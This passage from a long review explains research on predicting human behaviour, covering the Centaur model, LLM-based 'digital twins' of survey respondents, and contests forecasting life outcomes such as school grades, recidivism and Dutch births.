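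The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. But in the Qwen family of models, the gap between base models and instruction-following ones grew from 0.02 in an older generation to 0.16 in the newest, even though the base models kept improving. The gap was widest in tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may learn people's rules of thumb and typical mistakes from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. If so, the chatbots the public uses are slightly worse at predicting people than the base models they were made from.

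### Centaur

Further training can also have the opposite effect if its goal is to predict people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model trained on choices from psychology experiments. The data set, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the payouts which one is better. Binz and colleagues rewrote every session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened next.

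They started with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They left these unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. Then they trained the new parameters to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions. This fine-tuning took about five days on one graphics processor.

For the main test, the researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur received the transcript of one of these participants' sessions up to a certain point and gave probabilities for her next choice. The published score is the average negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to the choice she made. Undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability, which is easier to read. In a task with two options, always predicting 50–50 gives a typical probability of 50%.

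| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story around a familiar task (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options (three slot machines instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none available |

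Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one. The comparison was a little unfair, though, because Centaur could adjust to each new person using their earlier choices. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model once to all the training participants and used the same settings for every new person. The table also shows that fine-tuning clearly helped on the logic questions, but Centaur still typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of only 19%.

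### What Centaur's critics found

Some critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. A participant who has chosen the left slot machine five times will probably choose it again, and a model can learn this while ignoring the rest of the task. Centaur would then be doing roughly what Shannon's machine did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two studies from 2025, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, which found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the instructions or with only the history of choices. Each study covered just four experiments.

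Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained in the same way. Across 27 experiments, they kept the participants' choices but replaced what the participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and pushed their accuracy below chance, so the models must use more than the history of choices. The drop may exaggerate how much they rely on the other information, because a transcript full of placeholders is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could make predictions worse.

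Oh and Gobet also found that Centaur's size was mostly unnecessary for predicting new people in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Eight models of very different sizes typically assigned a probability of between 58% and 60% to the choices participants actually made, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the last. This looks like a ceiling, which may exist because people's choices are partly random, but Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method might also be missing patterns that another method could find.

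Model size mattered much more in 18 experiments that were not in the training data, where the typical probability ranged from 36% for the worst of the eight models to 45% for the best. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models on 160 experiments, but on the new experiments only three of them beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned.

The full-sized Centaur seems to transfer better. In a 2026 study, its developers tested it on Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on. Fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

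Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than simulating a whole session. In a simulation the model receives its own earlier choices instead of a real person's, so one unlikely choice can lead to others. Predicting a person's next hundred choices without watching her make them requires this kind of simulation. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three kinds of experiment and reported behaviour similar to people's. In one of them Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, and the human participants averaged 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted people well, but that the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from theirs, including in a task where participants have to adapt their choices partway through.

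Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it contains no account of the processes that produce a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. Neither objection makes Centaur's predictions less accurate, but both matter more when someone wants to use it in a new situation, where it helps to know why a prediction works and whether the reason still applies.

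Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur can help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after reading four expert ratings of each. Another AI model generated a possible rule, that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule described the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and saw that people sometimes followed a better expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mix of counting positive ratings and following the best expert. The new model fitted the data as well as Centaur and was simple enough to understand.

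All of these tests give the model a person's earlier choices in the same task. Knowing a person's age or education may help much less. In the 2026 study, Binz and colleagues added what they knew about each participant to the transcript, such as age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This had practically no effect on predictions, with changes ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers who build digital twins hope that much richer information about a person will help more.

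## Can a model answer as one particular person would?

### How to build and score a digital twin

To build a digital twin, researchers put what they know about a person into a language model's prompt. Some use a few demographic facts, and others use hundreds of earlier survey answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person.

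Sometimes a twin can copy an answer the person gave while talking about something else. More often, it has to infer the answer. A participant who says she is enrolled in school hasn't said whether she has a supervisor at work, but a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and information from which the model could infer the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, a twin has little information beyond what is typical.

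To score a twin, researchers ask the real person the same questions and compare the answers. They have to keep the person's answers out of the prompt, which is hard when the prompt includes an interview that may already contain them. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had more or less asked already. They also gave each person the survey again two weeks later to get a retest ceiling, which is how well people match their own earlier answers.

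### Twins built from interviews

The study recruited 1,052 American adults online in 2024. An AI interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours. It asked 99 scripted questions about their lives, health, money and politics, and made up about 80 follow-up questions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments.

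In November 2026 the team published a revision under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. The table shows how often each method picked the person's exact answer on 150 questions from the survey.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
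| Twin with a paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Twin with age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Twin with the person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on participants' answers, with both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

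The baseline is 59.3% and the ceiling is 79.5%, a gap of about 20 points. Demographic facts close only 5% of that gap. The interview and survey answers together close two thirds of it, which shows that the model uses information about the individual.

The fine-tuned model covers nearly 80%, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the same 150 questions, so it could learn how people with a certain background tend to answer them. That is impossible with a question nobody has answered yet. A more conventional statistical model, built from decision trees, reached 72.6% after training on about 840 people's answers to each question. Claude matched it without seeing anyone's answers to the question at hand.

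A small part of an interview provides most of its benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of the interview twins fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The twins' probabilities were also well calibrated. Twins given both the interview and survey answers had a Brier score 28% better than a forecast that gives everyone the same odds, based on how common each answer is in the sample.

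The twins did much worse at predicting choices in games. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In the trust game, a player sends money to another player, the amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to send back. Park and colleagues measured the twins' errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave a typical error of 0.28, while using people's own earlier choices gave 0.21. No prompted twin did better than predicting the average, and the twin with the interview and survey answers had an error of 0.29. Within each game, that twin's predictions correlated with people's choices at only 0.11 on average, against 0.44 for people's own earlier choices.

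The fine-tuned model did better, with an error of 0.24, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. A single guess can beat the average here because the median has the smallest typical error. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### What the "85%" meant

The 2024 version became known for finding that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. The twins matched 68.9% of the answers, while people matched 81.3% of their own. The twins ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had only the interview.

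The revision drops the 27 overlapping questions. On the remaining 150, the GPT-4o twins match 65.6% of answers, and their ratio is 83%. Adding Claude and the survey answers raises that ratio to 92%.

Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% by the same calculation. The GPT-4o twins covered only about 31% of the distance from baseline to ceiling. The original claim was arithmetically correct, but it made the twins seem much more individual than they were. Although three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, the revision is more cautious than the original and devotes much of its space to what the twins get wrong.

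### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues built their twins from survey answers alone. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, collected over four sessions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and others covered demographics, reasoning, attitudes to money and common errors of judgement. The dataset's creators had reported that twins built from it were 72% accurate, or 88% of the retest figure.

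Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Accuracy here means the distance-based measure.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
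|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers added almost nothing to the accuracy that the model reached with 14 demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, although 0.197 is still weak. (The correlation is above zero even with no personal information, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

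Correlation can rise a lot while accuracy barely changes. When predicting how far people felt a lack of control, replacing the demographic facts with the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins given the full set were better at predicting who felt less in control than others, but their answers were about as far from people's real ones as before.

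Peng and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the settings or the model they had chosen. Removing the randomness from GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation to 0.232, the best they found. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues repeated many of these tests on their own twins and got rather different results.

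*Insufficient individuation* means the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was typically 0.252 away from the answer of the person it was meant to imitate, but only 0.175 away from the answer of a model with no personal information.

*Stereotyping* is the tendency to answer as a typical member of the person's group would. The twins were closer still, at 0.132, to a model that had only the person's demographic facts. These comparisons are a little harsh on the twins, because a person's answer contains noise that no model can reproduce, and two versions of the same model share tendencies, so their answers will tend to be closer to each other than to any person's.

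The Claude twins given both interviews and survey answers did better on both counts. They agreed with their own person 73% of the time, with a demographics-only twin 69% of the time, and with a Claude given no personal information 64% of the time. Interviews alone did not quite prevent stereotyping, since twins given only interviews agreed slightly more with the demographics-only twin than with their own person.

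Even the best-informed twins' opinions followed political ideology more closely than the participants' own did, so a conservative's twin tended to be more consistently conservative than she was. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 among the best-informed twins and 0.57 among the twins based only on demographics.

*Representation bias* is a difference in accuracy between groups. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Park and colleagues also found a gap by education, but it shrank from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with the fullest data. The education groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they answered the same questions when asked twice, so the model may not be the cause of a gap this size.

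The *ideological biases* mostly did not follow a left-right divide. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more relaxed about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Park and colleagues looked specifically for a partisan lean and found almost none.

*Hyper-rationality* means that twins behave as if they were better informed or more logical than people. Peng and colleagues' twins answered factual questions almost perfectly. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option to a menu makes the similar but better option more popular. The twins showed a strong tendency to stick with the default option in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic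 experiment. A twin can therefore reproduce a famous human error without being able to predict when people will make it in a new setting, which makes it a poor guide for anyone who wants to exploit people's errors of judgement.

Park and colleagues use the same word for their twins' behaviour in the games, where it fits less well. In the trust game, players returned 47% of the tripled amount on average, so sending everything earned the most. People sent 68% of their money, while the best-informed twins sent 52%, a less profitable choice. A simpler explanation is that the model has a default amount and stays near it. It sent exactly half when it had no personal information, and adding the interviews and survey answers hardly changed that.

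### Splitting an answer into its parts

A low score can mean that the model is poor or that people are inconsistent. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tried to separate the two by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + general part + question-specific part + noise

In an invented example, people's average support for a new cycle lane is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ana answers 75. She tends to answer 5 points above the average whatever the question, which is the general part. She cycles to work, which adds 14 points on this particular question. She was also in a bad mood that day, which took off 4, so her answer was 60 + 5 + 14 − 4 = 75. If someone asks her again next month, the first three numbers will be the same, but the effect of her mood will probably be different.

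Ahn and colleagues first subtract the average answer, because a model can predict it without any information about Ana. This leaves her deviation, 15 points in this case. Its general and question-specific parts together make up the person-specific signal, which they call stable signal.

Researchers can estimate the typical sizes of these parts, though not their sizes in a single answer, by asking many people the same questions twice. Twin-2K-500 includes such repeats, about four weeks apart. Across 49 questions, people's deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.612. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, 61.2% of the variance in deviations is person-specific signal and 38.8% is noise. Noise here includes any real change of mind within the four weeks.

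The general part accounts for 6.4 points of the 61.2%, and the question-specific part for the other 54.8. People in these surveys therefore differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, and much less in whether they tend to answer high or low on everything.

Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of this the original Twin-2K-500 twins, which ran on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, had captured. The twins' predictions explained 5.3% of the variance in people's deviations, out of a possible 61.2%. They recovered about a third of the general part but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which were not in the prompt, recovered 58% of the questionspecific part, and not all of it, because those answers contain noise too.

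So most of what the twins missed was not noise. The little they captured was real, though. In Peng and colleagues' data, the twins explained 4.4% of the variance in deviations. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person the predictions meant for somebody else in the same study, this figure dropped to almost zero.

They also compared twins with a baseline that predicts, for each person, the average answer of the other participants. The baseline was more accurate in all four data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This is a poor result for the twins, but the baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins did not have. Someone with a new question doesn't have those answers either, and may well prefer a twin's estimate to none.

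### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. By Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the original Twin-2K-500 twins reached a high 89.0% of the retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues used the same collection of personal data but measured correlations across people, which predicting the average answer can't raise, and the twins did poorly.

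On the personality test in Park and colleagues' study, the correlation depended heavily on how the team calculated it. The interview twins' predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.83 when the team compared the five traits within each person, but at 0.56 when it compared people on one trait at a time. Most people share roughly the same pattern of high and low traits, so even the demographics-only twins reached 0.73 by the first method, although their typical error was the same as if they had predicted the average score for everybody.

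But the measure doesn't explain everything. With interviews and survey answers, the Claude twins' correlations across people were 0.64 on survey questions with graded answers and 0.76 on yes/no questions. The correlations for people's own retest were 0.76 and 0.88. A statistical adjustment for coarse answer scales raises these numbers, so they aren't strictly comparable with Peng and colleagues' 0.197, but it can't plausibly explain the whole difference between the twins' results and theirs.

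Some of the difference comes from using a better model. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' best-informed twins from 68.3% to 72.8%. But newer models didn't help in Peng and colleagues' studies, which suggests that a stronger model helps little unless the prompt contains relevant information.

How closely the personal data relate to the question is therefore a strong candidate for explaining the rest. The General Social Survey asks many similar questions, including more than a dozen about public spending and about as many about confidence in institutions. When Park and colleagues asked a twin one of these questions, they removed only that question from its prompt and left in the person's answers to the others. Peng and colleagues gave their twins a person's answers to personality tests and reasoning puzzles, then asked about hiring algorithms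 and luxury goods.

The two versions of Park and colleagues' study offer a rough test of this. In 2024 they gave some GPT-4o twins survey data without any answers from the same category as the question, and these twins reached 76% of the retest figure. In the revision, which removed only the answer to the question itself, GPT-4o twins with survey data reached 82%. Twins given only demographics reached 71% both times, so the advantage of survey data over demographics was about twice as large when closely related answers were available. The tests also differed in other ways (the earlier one covered only 100 people), so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

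Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within a single data set. The twins recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions on other topics, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable as their answers on policy. The prompts included each person's party and ideology, which probably helped mainly with the policy questions.

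Closeness also helps to explain why fine-tuning looked good in one study and bad in another. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model gained 6.2 points over the same model without fine-tuning, on questions for which it had seen other people's answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on new questions. Its answers became almost as varied as people's, which made them look more realistic as a group but didn't mean that each person got the right answer. According to Ahn and colleagues, the model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific signal as it had before fine-tuning.

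### What is still in dispute

It isn't clear whether twins fail because the personal data lack the relevant information or because the models don't use it. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model, ridge regression, to the same records that went into the prompts. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins, and 9.0% compared with 4.4% in Peng and colleagues' studies. This suggests that the records contain useful information that the language models didn't use. However, the regression had also learned from other people's answers to each question, which may account for part of its lead. Its 15.4% in Twin-2K-500 is also only a quarter of the variance that is stable.

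It is also uncertain how well the best current twins would do on unfamiliar questions. None of the four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined includes long interviews, and the twins in them ran on older or smaller models than Claude Opus 5.5, so their finding that a twin recovers a tenth of the question-specific signal may be out of date for the newest twins. On the other hand, Park and colleagues' good results are for survey questions, many of them close to something in the prompt. The games were the least familiar task in their study, and even the best-informed twin did no better than the average on them.

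More than half of the variance in deviations is stable for at least a few weeks, and the twins built from Twin-2K-500 captured less than a tenth of that stable part. So whichever side is right, people's inconsistency is not what currently limits the twins. For now, the surest way to learn what one person thinks about a subject is to have asked her about it before. An AI system that has talked with someone for months may already have many such answers, while one that has only her age, education and party has almost none.

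## Why are the outcomes of individual lives hard to predict?

A digital twin simulates how a person would respond today, but life outcomes, such as a child's school grades at 15, may be years away. Until recently, few researchers had measured how accurately anyone can predict such outcomes.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

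In 2017 the age-15 data existed but outsiders had not yet seen them, which made a fair contest possible. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe how it worked. Every team received the same records from birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, plus the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The teams then had to predict six outcomes for the rest:

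- the child's average grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family suffered eviction
- how much material hardship it went through
- whether the child's main carer lost a job
- whether the carer took part in job training

Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the best predictions had squared errors 81% as large as those from predicting the average for every child. Their typical error was therefore about 90% as large, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9.

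The organisers also asked an expert to pick four variables for a simple regression. The expert chose the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse.

The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They mostly failed on the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low, or those who were evicted.

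*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same study, because the original six could have been an unlucky choice. It tried up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical, such as height and weight, but they also included household income (R² of 0.53) and whether the carer was married to the child's other parent (0.63). Outcomes about parents were easier to predict (median R² of 0.11) than outcomes about teenagers (0.02).

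Here too, added complexity improved predictions very little. Compared with a regression on the single best variable, the full procedure raised R² by a median of 0.01. For height, it raised R² from 0.33 to 0.62, but the simple model also reached 0.62 when Cantrell and colleagues added one more variable, the child's height relative to other children at age 9. These results come from half of the families, and the team is keeping the other half for a final check.

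### Two kinds of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a prediction's error into two parts. Write X for everything the forecaster knows about a person, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. Then, on average,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first term on the right is irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical in the data. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for those people.

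Suppose three children have the same records but end up with grades of 2, 3 and 4 (invented numbers). The best possible prediction for all three is 3, which still leaves an irreducible average squared error of 2/3. A model that predicts 3.5 adds a learning error of 0.5², or 0.25, for a total of about 0.92, and a better algorithm can remove only the learning error.

To find out where the irreducible part of the error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study about their children's grades, deliberately including many whose children's grades the winning model had predicted badly. The parents of one child, Bella (not her real name), had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs, and her mother remembered a happy little girl. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but her real average was 1.50 (Salganik and Edin,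 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). After age 9, when the model's data on her ended, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella was left more or less without a parent. She later dropped out of school.

A survey at age 9 could not have recorded a death that happened later. In other families, the information existed but the study didn't capture it. Lola did better than the model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. No survey question covered this. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four options, so it put her in the same category as children with much milder troubles.

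These explanations are plausible, but people can find a reason for almost any outcome once they know it. Lundberg and colleagues tried to limit this problem by having an interviewer who didn't know the child's grades ask the main questions. The 40 life stories can show what kinds of events may contribute to the error, but not how much of it is irreducible.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Records on more people reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person reduce irreducible error but make learning harder, because fewer people share any given combination of facts. With only 1,000 variables, a model that allows every pair to interact has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge had data on only about 2,000 families.

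### Lives as sequences of events

National registers cover far more people. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec, a model they built using Danish registers covering millions of people. It treats a life roughly as a language model treats a text. Events such as a diagnosis or a change of job take the place of words, and the model learns which sequences tend to precede which outcomes. They used it to predict early deaths and aspects of people's personalities.

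Newspapers reported that life2vec could predict death with about 78% accuracy. That figure was for a sample in which half the people had died. Only a small percentage of middle-aged Danes die within a few years, so a prediction that one of them will die is much less reliable than the figure suggests.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an event happens to 1% of people. A test catches 80% of those it will happen to and correctly clears 90% of the rest. Among 10,000 people, the results look like this:

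| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Cleared | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged people, or about 7.5%, will have the event. In a balanced sample of 100 people from each group, the same test would flag 80 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 89% of its flags would be right. The share is much lower in the real population because there are 99 times as many people who could be flagged wrongly. The test's overall accuracy in that population is about 90%, which is worse than the 99% from predicting that nobody will have the event.

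Flagged people are 7.5 times as likely as the average person to have the event, so the flag has some value. It could justify offering them a free check-up, but it would be a very bad reason to lock them up.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

American courts have used risk scores for years to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested one of them, a commercial product called COMPAS, on defendants from a Florida county. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time. Volunteers recruited online read a short description of each defendant, and their pooled answers were right about 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was also right about 67% of the time.

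A little under half of the defendants in the Florida data were arrested again, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. The base-rate problem is therefore mild here, but the score was still only about ten percentage points more accurate than that.

In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But the volunteers had been told after each answer whether they were right, and judges seldom get feedback so quickly. Without it, people did worse and algorithms outperformed them. Algorithms also did better when both had more detailed information. The 2018 study's finding that a complicated score adds little to a simple one therefore holds, but the feedback made unaided human judgement look better than it is.

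A weak predictor can still be useful if the alternative is worse. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges with a model in bail decisions could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40% with no increase in crime.

### Births in the Netherlands

A contest to predict births is the best recent test of whether larger datasets and newer models help. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to 2020. Some teams used government registers of nearly six million people, including data on income, education, housing and family. Others used a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

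The contest scored models by F1, the harmonic mean of two shares. The first is the share of people who had a child that the model correctly predicted would have one, and the second is the share of people predicted to have a child who did. A model needs to do well on both to get a high F1, and a perfect score is 1. The best register model scored 0.59. Out of 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model predicted that about 175 would, and it was right about 96 of them.

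That winner was an ensemble of decision trees, an established method. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned large language model both scored 0.57. Sivak and colleagues found that training on more than about 100,000 people barely improved predictions further, and that combining the best models didn't help. All five top register models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. With these records, neither the number of people nor the algorithm seems to be the main obstacle.

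The model based on the small survey did better than the one based on the registers, with an F1 of 0.76. Part of this lead arose because more people in the survey sample had a child (22% against 15%), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But the survey model also had smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people. Its main advantage was a survey question about whether and when people intended to have a child. A regression on that question alone scored 0.64, and most of the submitted models did not beat it.

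Language models may still help where researchers have few cases or where the records are written text. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) turns survey records into sentences and fine-tunes a language model on them, so that what the model learned from other text can make up for a small sample. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The result is impressive, but how well people write already reflects their cognitive ability. The essays therefore resemble an early measurement of the outcome, which they would not if the outcome were an eviction or a lost job.

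So the newer results have not moved the limit much. They do make a small sample a less convincing excuse for it.

### Missing data or chance?

Sara McLanahan, who helped to run the Fragile Families Challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that its results could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories are missing some important variables.

The Dutch contest supports the second explanation to some extent. One question about people's plans was more useful for prediction than the records of millions of other people. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 for people who had both, so each source contained useful information that the other lacked. Neither included medical records or genetic data.

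Sivak and colleagues also tried to measure luck directly. Lives can't be repeated to find the highest score a forecaster could reach, so the researchers estimated it with a simulation. The simulated couples know whether they want a child and never change their minds, but chance decides in which month they conceive, whether the pregnancy succeeds and whether contraception fails. A forecaster who knew everyone's age, partnership status and intentions would score between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register population and between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey sample, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

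For the survey, the simulated luck would account for between a quarter and just over half of the gap between the best model and a perfect score. This is only a rough guide, because F1 scores don't divide neatly into parts. For the registers, it would account for less than a third. The simulation leaves out every other kind of luck, such as a break-up or a sudden illness, so the real ceiling is probably lower. But some of what it treats as luck may have causes that doctors will one day be able to measure.

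Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that error is "irreducible" only relative to a particular set of information, so an outcome that looks unpredictable today may be easy to predict with tomorrow's data. Lundberg and colleagues' definition already allows for this, since their irreducible error shrinks when the forecaster learns more about each person. The Challenge measured how well several thousand survey variables can predict outcomes six years ahead, so a low R² there doesn't establish a permanent limit on prediction.

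Yan and Rahal's argument is strongest for Lola and Hennessey, whose circumstances a better survey could have recorded. It is weaker for Bella. A medical scan might have shown that her father was in danger, but a forecaster would also have needed to foresee her mother's depression and how Bella would cope with both. Each step depends on other people and events outside the family, so the list of things to measure has no obvious end.

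In practice, how far ahead we forecast matters more than whether such events are fundamentally random. A school that hears about the death the week it happens can revise its expectations for Bella, but it could hardly have foreseen the death when she was nine.

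## Are crowds easier to predict than individuals?

Crowds are sometimes easier to predict than individuals, depending on why the predictions about individuals go wrong and whether the people in the crowd affect one another. The best register models in the Dutch contest all missed the same fifth of the people who went on to have a child. But we can estimate how many babies a country will have next year without knowing who those people are, because this year's total is a good guide. Births seem to fit the view of Asimov's psychohistorians that individuals are unpredictable but masses are not.

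### When errors cancel

Suppose a forecaster guesses how warmly each person in a town feels about the mayor, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is typically off by 20 points. If her errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, then her error about the average of n people will typically be

20 / √n

That is 2 points for 100 people and 0.2 points for 10,000. To halve the error, she needs four times as many people.

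Real errors are seldom independent. If her errors about any two people correlate at ρ, the typical error is

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term inside the root shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first doesn't. With a correlation of only 0.01, her error for 10,000 people is about 2 points, ten times what the simple rule gives, and it stays about 2 points for ten million. Errors correlate whenever the forecaster is wrong about something that affects many people at once, for example if she hasn't heard about the mayor's new parking charges.

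### Simulated publics

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested whether errors cancel out when language models stand in for the public. It compared real Americans' answers to nearly 300 questions with those of their "digital twins", language models answering in their place. The simulated percentages were wrong by 12 points on average.

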